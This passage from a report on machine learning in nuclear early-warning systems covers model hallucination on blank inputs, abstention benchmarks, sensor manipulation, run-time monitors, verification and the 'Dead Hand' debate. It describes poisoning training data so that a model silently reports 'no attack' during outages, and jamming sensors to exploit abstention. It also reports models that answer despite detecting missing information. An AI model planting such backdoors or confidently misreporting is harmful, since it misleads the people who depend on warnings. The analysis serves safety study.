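|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered as if the image were valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
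| Wrong, different kind | Answered as if the image were valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Answered as if the image were valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method also reduced mirages in the nine other models tested, though these were mostly small by current standards. However, it made the model decline to answer about some valid images, and how often this happened was hard to control. The share ranged from 3.5 to 25 percent across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions.

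The third row matters most for a sensor that keeps sending its last good image, which would be of the right kind, from the right place, and perhaps only a few minutes old. When the researchers trained the model on only correct and blank images, mirages on blank images disappeared, but the model still answered 92 percent of the time when it received a wrong image. The training worked mainly for the kinds of failure that the engineers had thought to include.

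A simple check outside the model can catch some of these failures. In one example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model judged that a blank image matched a question about a kidney scan. A separate program measured how much the brightness varied across the image, found no variation and marked the image as blank. Ordinary circuits detect a broken wire in a similar way. A frozen image would pass this check, so engineers would also have to compare time stamps or successive images.

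### Whether models abstain when information is insufficient

Often an input arrives but lacks the information needed for an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with missing details, false premises and unknown answers. Each set also contains answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by always abstaining (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026). Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Models trained to reason step by step were 24 percent worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where they had received the most training.

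A model may detect that information is missing and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable but often failed to abstain when it wasn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions that lacked essential information. Designers can't assume, then, that a model will report a gap it detects.

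Newer models differ greatly in how often they abstain when the right answer is missing. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced each right answer with a wrong one and asked again. The table shows how often six of the models abstained.

| Model | Right answer available | Right answer removed |
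|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

ChatGPT Astra's high abstention rate in the last column is weak evidence that it could recognize when no answer was right, because it abstained almost as often when a right answer was available. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points, so these rates mostly reflect each model's general willingness to answer.

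Some of the abstentions when a right answer was available were probably sensible, because the questions were hard and a model should abstain when it doesn't know the answer. The test is also weaker because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

Results were better when models could examine the data themselves. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models up to four decades of raw satellite data and asked how the land had changed. For 12 of the 238 questions, the satellites had too few clear views to support a conclusion. Each model tried these 12 questions three times, for a total of 36 attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported insufficient evidence in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

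Some of the cautious models abstained too often. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 46 to 67 percent of their attempts on one group of answerable questions, usually without looking at an image. When they answered, they were right at least 85 percent of the time. In a warning system, abstaining this often would create so many unnecessary requests for human judgment that operators might start to ignore them.

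### How scoring rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that developers' own tests encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who compete for high scores end up favouring models that guess.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of 100 questions correctly, and each correct answer earns one point. If it guesses every time, it can expect 20 points and 80 wrong answers. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it scores zero and ranks lower, despite giving no wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, guessing has an expected score of 20 − 80 = −60, so abstaining is better.

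If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 point and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in a test's instructions.

A warning system would need different penalties for false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point, a false alarm loses 9, a missed attack loses 99, and abstaining scores 0. The best policy is to report an attack when its probability is above 90 percent, report no attack when it is below 1 percent, and abstain in between. This policy works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that confidently describes a blank image would not abstain when its input is missing.

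The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate". It gave wrong answers to 4 percent of the questions it did not get right, and abstained or answered only partly on the rest. This result shows that developers can build models that rarely guess at facts, but not that the scoring rule was the reason.

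Better scoring alone does not solve the problem of missing inputs. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a model, using only valid images, to refuse unanswerable questions. It still answered 77 percent of the time when the image was blank or wrong. Apparently, a model has to be rewarded for abstaining on the specific kind of input it should decline.

### Random noise and deliberate manipulation

Engineers can measure how random noise affects a model by adding it to thousands of known inputs and counting how often the output changes, and in which direction. They can also reduce the noise by combining readings. If each reading has an independent random error of about 10 units, the average of 100 readings has an error of about 1. But an enemy who adds 5 units to every reading shifts the average by 5, no matter how many readings the system combines.

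Zhang and colleagues also compared missing data with corrupted data. As a control, they deleted a random 5 percent of the clear satellite images for some questions, and only 12 percent of the previously correct answers changed. For other questions, they altered the data from only one satellite, usually by scaling its values up or down by as much as 20 percent from 2018 onward. These alterations made 53.5 percent of the previously correct answers wrong, and 91 percent of the changed answers moved in the direction of the alteration.

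The models could have found the problem by comparing satellites, since the data from the others were still accurate, but most did not. Of the wrong attempts in these cases, 21 percent mentioned a break in the data and only 3.5 percent blamed the instrument. When asked whether a stable forest in Argentina had become less green, GPT-6 Sol noted in one attempt that a second satellite showed no significant decline, but it still reported a decline. In June 1980, by contrast, officers doubted the false missile counts partly because the command posts showed different figures.

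Strong models were also vulnerable. Claude Opus 5.5 changed 7 of its 21 right answers and GPT-6 Sol changed 11 of 19. Some answers may have stayed right by luck, for example because the model would have given the same answer without any data. Only 7.5 percent of the right answers stayed right in a way that such luck could not explain.

The researchers changed the data to imitate a faulty instrument, without looking for a weakness in any particular model. An attacker could cause worse failures by designing adversarial inputs to produce a particular error. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, reported that no robust defence against such inputs existed, despite several years of research. They were especially worried about supporting systems, such as satellites that relay images and communications, because these are more likely to use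 machine learning and often have weaker security than the core nuclear systems. A state might attack a satellite without knowing that it also served nuclear forces.

When an attacker corrupts a warning system's inputs, the kind of error depends on the attacker's aim. A state planning a first strike would want the system to miss it, while a group trying to start a war between two other countries would want a false alarm. An average error rate from tests with random noise would be a poor guide to either danger, because attackers can look for the rare input that causes the error they want.

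An attacker can also cause failures by poisoning the training data. Adding or relabeling examples before training may give the model an error that appears only when it receives a certain input. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant such an error in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The experiment showed that poisoning a larger training set does not necessarily take more documents. However, the error only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment did not show that the same number of documents could produce a specific false report.

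Ahmed and colleagues used training examples to teach models to decline to answer when an image is blank. Their work suggests that the same approach could set how a warning model responds to a lost sensor. Someone who could label the blank examples "no attack" might teach the model to report no attack during every outage, and ordinary accuracy tests with working sensors would not reveal it.

### What this suggests for nuclear warning

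The conclusions about nuclear warning are inferences, because none of these experiments used a nuclear system. Most used general-purpose models, which may fail differently from a narrow classifier trained on radar or satellite readings. A classifier with only two outputs cannot make up a detailed scene, but it also has no output for reporting that its input is missing.

Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, worries that a warning model could present wrong information as if it were accurate, and emphasizes the risk of false alarms. He points out that militaries have extensive records of older missile launches but may have to simulate newer ones. Those simulations would also need to include blank, frozen and altered sensor data. Otherwise the model would have no examples of the situation in which its warning would matter most, an attack in which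 the enemy had already damaged the sensors.

Missing inputs are easier to test than unfamiliar attacks, because engineers can disconnect a radar on a quiet day and see what the model reports, without needing data from a real attack. Asadi and colleagues recommend that developers routinely remove each type of input in this way. The test would show whether a failed sensor can cause a false alarm. It is harder to find out whether the failure could hide a real attack, because engineers would have to combine the outage with simulated missiles.

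An enemy could also exploit abstention. In one of the models that Ahmed and colleagues had trained to abstain, blurring a valid image raised the abstention rate from 29 to 63 percent. Abstaining is reasonable when an image is unclear, but it means that an enemy may only need to degrade the data. Jamming a sensor could hide an attack if the warning system treated every abstention as an all-clear, or cause a false alarm if it treated every abstention as an alarm.

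## Building a fixed default around a machine-learning component

Engineers who cannot control which way a model fails can still control how the rest of the system uses its output. They surround the unchanged model with ordinary software that follows written rules, such as "raise the alarm only above this probability" or "if no output arrives within ten seconds, call the duty officer". Anyone can read and test these rules. This design is the best argument that designers can fix a failure direction in advance. A similar approach works well in aircraft, but it works less well for nuclear warning, mainly because the surrounding software has no good way to check whether the model is right.

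### A threshold for acting

The simplest rule compares the model's probability of attack, *p*, with a threshold. Let *C*₁ be the cost of a false alarm and *C*₂ the cost of a missed attack. If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁, because acting is a mistake only when there is no attack. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *pC*₂. Acting is therefore better when

*pC*₂ > (1 − *p*)*C*₁, or *p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

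The same reasoning gave the threshold *F*/(*F* + *M*) for launching on silence. The harms *F* and *M* depend on what "acting" means, so one model can have several thresholds. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Action | Cost of false alarm to cost of missed attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Call a duty officer | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Send bomber crews to their aircraft | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Take a step that could start a war | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

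With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The system ignores every doubtful warning, which is a fail-safe default that anyone can check, but it also misses more attacks. The two-sensor network described earlier reported only a 95 percent probability during a real attack, with both sensors working, so this rule would have ignored the attack.

The rule also doesn't catch errors made with high confidence. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a US Navy officer's master's thesis, cites an experiment in which a network labelled an image of static as a lion with 99.99 percent confidence. A false attack warning with that score would pass the 99.9 percent threshold.

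Raising the confidence threshold helps less than it seems to. Going from 99.9 to 99.9999 percent only about doubles the amount by which the attack score must exceed the no-attack score, from 6.9 to 13.8. An unfamiliar input that produces the first gap may well produce the second, since in some networks the gap grows without limit as inputs move away from the training data.

What matters is how often the model is this confident when nothing is happening. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of an attack on any given day, and the model always detects one. If it also gives a false report above the threshold on one day in 10,000, then only about 1 percent of its reports are real:

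0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01.

The true probability would reach 99.9 percent only if such false reports occurred on no more than one day in a billion, or about once in 2.7 million years. Designers can choose any threshold, but the false-report rate depends on the model and on what its sensors encounter.

### Abstention rules and conformal prediction

An abstention rule adds a third choice: passing the case to a person. If this choice carries a loss of *C*₀, the system should act only when the expected loss from acting is lower than *C*₀, that is, when *p* is above 1 − *C*₀/*C*₁. It should stand down only when *p* is below *C*₀/*C*₂. With losses of 1,000 for a false alarm (*C*₁), 1 for a missed attack (*C*₂) and 0.1 for calling a person (*C*₀), the system acts when *p* is above 99.99 percent, stands down when it is below 10 percent and calls someone in between.

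The rule depends on the model's probabilities being as accurate on future data as they were when engineers checked them. If they are not, the model's most confident mistakes go through without review, because the person sees only the cases where the model's confidence is low.

Conformal prediction needs a weaker assumption. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, and produces a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. Engineers hold back some labelled examples, say 999. For each, they record an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. They take the 990th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new input, the set contains every label whose error score is no higher than the cutoff.

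If the cutoff is 0.7, for example, a label needs a probability of at least 30 percent to enter the set. A reading with an 80 percent probability of attack gives the set {attack}. One with a 60 percent probability gives {attack, no attack}, which amounts to an abstention.

The set will contain the correct label at least 99 percent of the time. This is because the new input's error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, which are its own and those of the 999 held-back examples. It therefore has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the 990 smallest.

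This argument assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the held-back examples, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 were equally likely. A reading from an ordinary day next month might nearly meet this assumption, but one from the first day of a nuclear war would not, especially if the enemy had planned the attack to look unlike anything in the data.

Rare events cause a second problem, because the 99 percent is an average over all inputs. If one reading in 1,000 is an attack, the method can leave "attack" out of the set during every attack and still meet its guarantee. Engineers can correct this by calculating a separate cutoff for each label, but they would need at least 99 examples of real attacks to guarantee 99 percent coverage of attacks. With fewer, they would have to include "attack" in every set to meet the guarantee, so the system could never give an all-clear. Simulated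 attacks could supply the missing examples, but then the guarantee would cover only attacks that resemble the simulations.

### Run-time assurance in a fighter aircraft

Thresholds and conformal sets both depend on the model's own scores. Run-time assurance does not. A simple, checked monitor watches what a complex component is doing and switches to a fixed fallback when a limit is about to be crossed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. It works in four steps:

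1. A complex component flies the aircraft. In the F-16 this is the pilot, but it could be a neural network.
2. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin.
3. If the predicted path meets the terrain or its margin, a switch takes control from the pilot.
4. The fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It hands control back once the aircraft will clear the ground.

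In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. A car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but its brakes are no longer of any use. If the car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, it needs

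*v*²/(2*a*) = 44.7²/(2 × 8) ≈ 125 metres

to stop, so a monitor must apply the brakes at least that far from the wall. The calculation is the same whoever is driving. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again when they replace or retrain the complex component, which makes the method attractive for machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues add that it should increase confidence in a system, not excuse a primary component that nobody has reason to trust.

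Auto GCAS has a good record. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Both organizations helped build the system and so have an interest in its success, but their counts are close and at least one rescue is on video. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will install it on two of its aircraft types.

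The standards body ASTM based F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, on this switching design. Hobbs and colleagues report that a second version also allows designs that adjust a component's commands instead of replacing them.

### The monitor's own default

A monitor can fail too, so it needs its own default. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. It checks for missing "heartbeats", the regular signals by which components show that they are running, and rejects data outside a reasonable range. Without these checks, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground.

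In doubtful cases, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control. This reduces false recoveries but makes the system more likely to miss an impending collision. The designers had a practical reason to avoid false recoveries, since one pilot told researchers that a single one would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out when a recovery would feel like interference, engineers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The engineers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

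Leaving control to the pilot is safe only if the pilot can fly the aircraft. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off into cloud in South Korea. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft's systems indicated that Auto GCAS had failed, which also prevented the pilot from starting an automatic recovery himself. The main horizon display kept moving but showed the wrong attitude without any warning, and the backup display showed a different one. The pilot could not work out the aircraft's attitude and ejected at 710 feet.

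Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) notes that investigators never found the source of the electrical fault and did not blame the pilot. The same fault had disabled the automatic protection and corrupted the instruments the pilot needed to manage without it. A nuclear warning system that hands doubtful cases to an operator has the same weakness if the operator's screens rely on the same power, links or sensors as the model.

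### Why a monitor cannot check whether a warning is true

A simple monitor around a warning model could enforce limits that engineers can write down and test. It could check that readings arrive on time, that each image differs from the last, and that the number of missiles is physically possible. It could withhold a warning unless a radar and a satellite both reported something. It could also block any order that lacked a valid code, whatever the model's output.

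Auto GCAS can predict a collision from altitude, speed, a map and the laws of motion, but no comparable calculation shows whether a warning of an enemy missile launch is true. A monitor that could reliably tell a real attack from a false alarm would be the warning system the designers wanted, so they would not need the model.

| | Ground collision | Attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor must establish | Whether the aircraft can still clear the ground | Whether an enemy has launched missiles |
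| What it can use | Position, speed and a terrain map | Other sensors, which may share the model's errors |
| Fallback | Level the wings and climb | Hold back, which is wrong in a real attack, or act, which is wrong without one |

A second sensor is still valuable. In June 1980, American officers rejected false missile counts partly because the satellites and radars showed nothing. But a second sensor has its own error rate, so the system still has to weigh probabilities. The surest check is to wait until the missiles should have landed, but by then a real attack would have succeeded.

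The last row of the table shows the more fundamental difference. Climbing is almost always safe for an aircraft, and the designers could list the exceptions, such as refuelling and landing. A warning system has no action that is safe both in a real attack and in a false alarm. Run-time assurance can therefore enforce a fail-safe default by blocking action without certain evidence, but it cannot also protect the country against a missed attack.

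### Three million trials for one in a million

If the monitor cannot check the model's answers in use, engineers might try to show beforehand that wrong answers are rare enough. The calculation for warhead subsystems applies here too. If the model fails with probability *r* in each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

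(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8,200 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8.2 million years |

American warhead designers have to meet the second rate for each accident, and commercial aviation applies the third to catastrophic failures per flight hour.

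A computer can run three million simulated trials quickly, but the trials must also be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve. A million images taken by one satellite on one night share the same weather, sunlight and equipment, so engineers may learn little more from them than from a single trial. If they retrain the model after a failure, they have a new model and must start counting again from zero.

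Engineers could run representative trials for false alarms by feeding the model live data in peacetime without connecting its output to anything. Ten years without a false alarm would show that the daily rate was probably below 3/3,650, or about one in 1,200. That would be useful, but it is far from one in a million and would not cover a crisis in which an enemy was jamming the sensors.

Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so *n* is zero for missed attacks and the calculation sets no limit on the failure rate. Falcone calls data from real nuclear crises "extremely limited" and expects developers to train on wargames instead. He warns that this could bias a model toward nuclear use, citing an analysis that found players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 strategic games. The concern applies most to models that advise on decisions, but a simulated attack used to test a warning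 model also reflects what its designers think an enemy would do.

Even successful emergency systems have few recorded uses in real emergencies. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that an automatic emergency landing system has had only one recorded real activation, which went well. One success in one trial shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95 percent. If the 12 F-16 rescues were 12 successes in 12 attempts, the failure rate of Auto GCAS would be below about 22 percent at the same confidence level. People trust these systems much more than these limits alone would justify because engineers can also calculate how an aircraft will move and try the manoeuvre in flight tests.

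Warhead designers get around the testing limit in a similar way, by relying on weak links that melt at a known temperature. Donnell considers a safety feature predictable only if it depends on attributes that engineers can identify, analyze, test, control and verify. No one has found such an attribute in a neural network's response to an unfamiliar attack.

### What formal verification can prove

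Mathematical proof can also overcome the testing limit, because it can cover infinitely many inputs at once. In formal verification, engineers specify a range of inputs and a property that the output must have. A program then tries to prove that the output has this property for every input in the range, or to find an input for which it does not.

In the two-sensor network, for example, the gap between the scores was 4 × satellite + 4 × radar − 5. If both readings are between 0 and 0.1, the gap is at most 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 − 5 = −4.2, so the probability of attack is at most 1.5 percent. Testing individual readings could not establish this for every reading in the range. Real networks have many layers, and the tools calculate similar bounds layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the range into smaller pieces and try again, which can take impractically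 long.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest between tools for verifying neural networks. The networks range from about 100 adjustable numbers to 138 million. One detects possible aircraft collisions from five inputs. Many of the problems concern stability, such as proving that a network gives an image the same label if every pixel changes by no more than 1/255 of its range. Others are closer to safety rules. For example, a tool has to prove that a network's estimate of how long an aircraft part will last stays within a certain range whenever the inputs are in specified ranges.

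The contest's scoring favors giving no result over guessing. A correct result earns 10 points, no result earns 0 and a wrong result loses 150, so a tool should answer only if its result has more than a 150/160, or about 94 percent, chance of being correct.

The more complex designs are still difficult to verify. For one set of problems, that benchmark's organizers cut image transformers down to two or three layers, and these networks correctly labelled only about 60 percent of ordinary test images. One team's tool uses conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but it then provides a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

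The main limitation is that somebody has to write down the property to be proved, and nobody can specify "every real attack" as a range of sensor readings. Larger networks and faster tools would not change this. A proof of stability shows that small changes in the input do not alter the network's answer, but if the original answer was wrong, it is wrong throughout the range the proof covers.

Designers can, however, guarantee a failure direction in advance for particular faults that they specify. Suppose the software enters 0 whenever the radar in the two-sensor network fails. The satellite reading cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 4 + 0 − 5 = −1, and the probability of attack cannot exceed 27 percent. With a threshold of 99.9 percent, the system can never raise an alarm while the radar is out. This also means that an enemy can prevent the alarm by disabling the radar.

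### How defaults combine

A component's default is safe only if the next stage responds to it safely. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. Shutting down the engines is the right default on the ground, but the spacecraft was still in the air, and it crashed even though no part had failed.

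The same problem can arise with a model that gives no output when its confidence is low. The next stage may treat the missing output as an all-clear or as a sign of attack, so whether "no output" is fail-safe depends on how that stage is designed.

Adding a person at the next stage does not necessarily solve the problem. Falcone describes automation bias, the habit of relying on a computer's output instead of seeking information independently. In the research he cites, this bias seemed mainly to make people miss things the computer had not pointed out. An operator who is used to a reliable alarm may therefore assume nothing is wrong when the model raises no alarm, even when instructed to check.

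The danger is greatest in a fail-deadly chain. For Perimeter's reserve command post, losing contact with Moscow was one of the conditions for ordering a launch. A machine-learning component could manage the communication links in such a system, with a run-time monitor that shuts the links down when the component behaves strangely. Engineers who looked only at the component would call this shutdown fail-safe, but it would cut the command post off from Moscow and so meet one of the conditions for launch.

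The effect can be large even if every other safeguard works. In the invented figures used earlier for Perimeter, innocent outages happened on one day in 1,000, and one in 10,000 of them coincided with false sensor readings. Silence together with such readings then meant an 89 percent chance of an attack. If a cautious monitor shuts the links down often enough to raise innocent outages to one day in 100, the calculation becomes

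0.81 / (0.81 + 1) ≈ 0.45,

where 0.81 and 1 are the numbers of days per million on which the post sees both signals with and without an attack. The same observations now mean only a 45 percent chance of an attack. Unless somebody tells the officers at the post how often the monitor acts, they will go on treating silence as the stronger evidence it used to be.

Because of problems like these, Leveson considers AI an "unassurable" technology. She would prohibit it in nuclear command systems and have designers use as little software in them as possible. Verification tools have improved since 2019, and her rule seems too strict for a model whose only effect is to call an officer who has independent instruments. Her argument is much harder to answer when a model's output, or its absence, passes through several stages before anyone examines it. Testing each stage separately would not reveal the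 problem, because each could meet its specification.

Designers can reduce the risk by having the monitor send a distinct "shut down" message over a separate line when it shuts down safely, so that the command post stops counting its silence as evidence. But a sudden power failure might cut both lines before the message got through. Only the people who write the launch conditions can keep the resulting silence from looking like an attack, by requiring evidence that a power failure or a shutdown could not produce.

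## The proposal for an AI retaliation system and the rules on human control

The same year Leveson argued for banning AI from nuclear command systems, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need AI to order retaliation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond to an attack.

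### The case for deciding in advance

Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the time to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. An engineer quoted by Lowther and McGiffin said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Cruise missiles that are hard to detect on radar could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone knew an attack had begun.

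American commanders have to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct their forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin feared that an enemy could kill the president or cut communications before the commanders completed these steps.

Their solution was for the president to approve responses to various attacks ahead of time. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces. Lowther (2019) called this sequence "decide-detect-direct" in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a reply to his critics. Killing the president would not prevent retaliation, because the president would already have decided.

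"Dead hand" is a misleading name for the proposed American system, which would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack and might not wait for a nuclear explosion. Perimeter's reserve post needed confirmed nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow before it could act. The American system would be fail-deadly in that losing the president would not stop it, but its trigger would be a warning of attack rather than a loss of contact, so a convincing false alarm could be enough to start a war.

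AI was one of four options in the article. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and respond, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could attack first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles near its enemies' borders, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three. Absorbing a strike, for instance, would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders.

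They were also more cautious about AI than their title suggests. They called it "no panacea" and said its failures were numerous. They noted that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it can't practice nuclear war that way. They thought AI would be most useful for detecting an attack and selecting a planned response, and that it might ease the time pressure "to a small degree".

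They returned to the idea in March 2024 with "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", published on the national security website War on the Rocks, which had also published the original article. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, cite both articles for the view that the United States needs such a system to deter nuclear attacks.

### The critics and Lowther's answers

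O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the claim that leaders were running out of time to respond to an attack. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would get more warning, although it would be harder to tell where the weapon would land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, but pointed out that this danger had existed for decades. He is persuasive about the glider and the torpedo, but less so about cruise missiles, because an old danger can still justify a better command system.

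His objection about data is harder to answer. An enemy would try to mislead American sensors before a war and to destroy them once it began. A Go program has complete and accurate data about the board, but a warning system would have to work with false, missing and contradictory reports. O'Brien asked how an automated system would handle the loss of its data feeds, which Lowther and McGiffin's article does not specify. A system that ignored the loss might fail in the kind of attack it was meant to deter.

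In an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Horowitz said that training data would be a problem because developers would have to rely entirely on simulations.

Lowther replied that critics demanded perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes because of stress, bias and groupthink. He wrote that the United States had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of protection, and that an AI system would need them too. He also expected AI to overcome its 2019 limits. He was right that AI would keep improving, but there are still no recordings of a nuclear attack to train it on. Layers of protection also take time. If six minutes are enough for several independent checks on the AI, they may also be enough for a president to make the decision.

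Deterrence is still the best argument for the proposal, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how reliable the system would have to be. Suppose the leadership faces a one in 1,000 chance of a surprise attack each year, and the system would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch did about as much harm as an attack, the system would be worth having only if it launched by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. Engineers would need roughly 6,000 years of error-free operation to show this with 95 percent confidence, by the earlier rule that *n* trials without a failure support a rate of about 3/*n*.

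Critics also thought that the United States had safer ways to protect its ability to retaliate. Horowitz told Field that a country whose forces can survive a first strike can tolerate shorter warning times, because it can retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike means there has already been a first. This is true, but an automated system would not stop incoming missiles either. Its advantages are that it could fire American missiles before they were destroyed and would not need a living president.

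Submarines largely provide the first advantage because they are hard to find, but not the second, since a surviving crew may still be waiting for an order. O'Brien's suggestions for this problem included mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air to stay up longer. He also suggested giving American submarines letters of last resort, like Britain's. A letter that ordered retaliation would be just as fail-deadly as Lowther and McGiffin's system, but a submarine crew could spend days finding out whether the country had really been attacked.

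O'Brien did want AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. With software that linked them sooner, analysts could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that nuclear warheads had probably arrived there. This use is much less risky than an AI retaliation system, because analysts can check a link between two photographs before anyone acts on it.

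### Testing whether automation makes a threat more credible

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond automatically to an enemy's actions. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the appeal is that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing whether the other side will lose its nerve. A leader can decide at the last moment that retaliation would be suicidal, but a computer would retaliate anyway unless programmed not to.

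Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026) tested this idea on British citizens and members of parliament (MPs). In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the threat in both versions.

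Each member of the public read only one of the two versions. The MPs read both, in random order, because there were too few to divide into groups. The MPs' results come from an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

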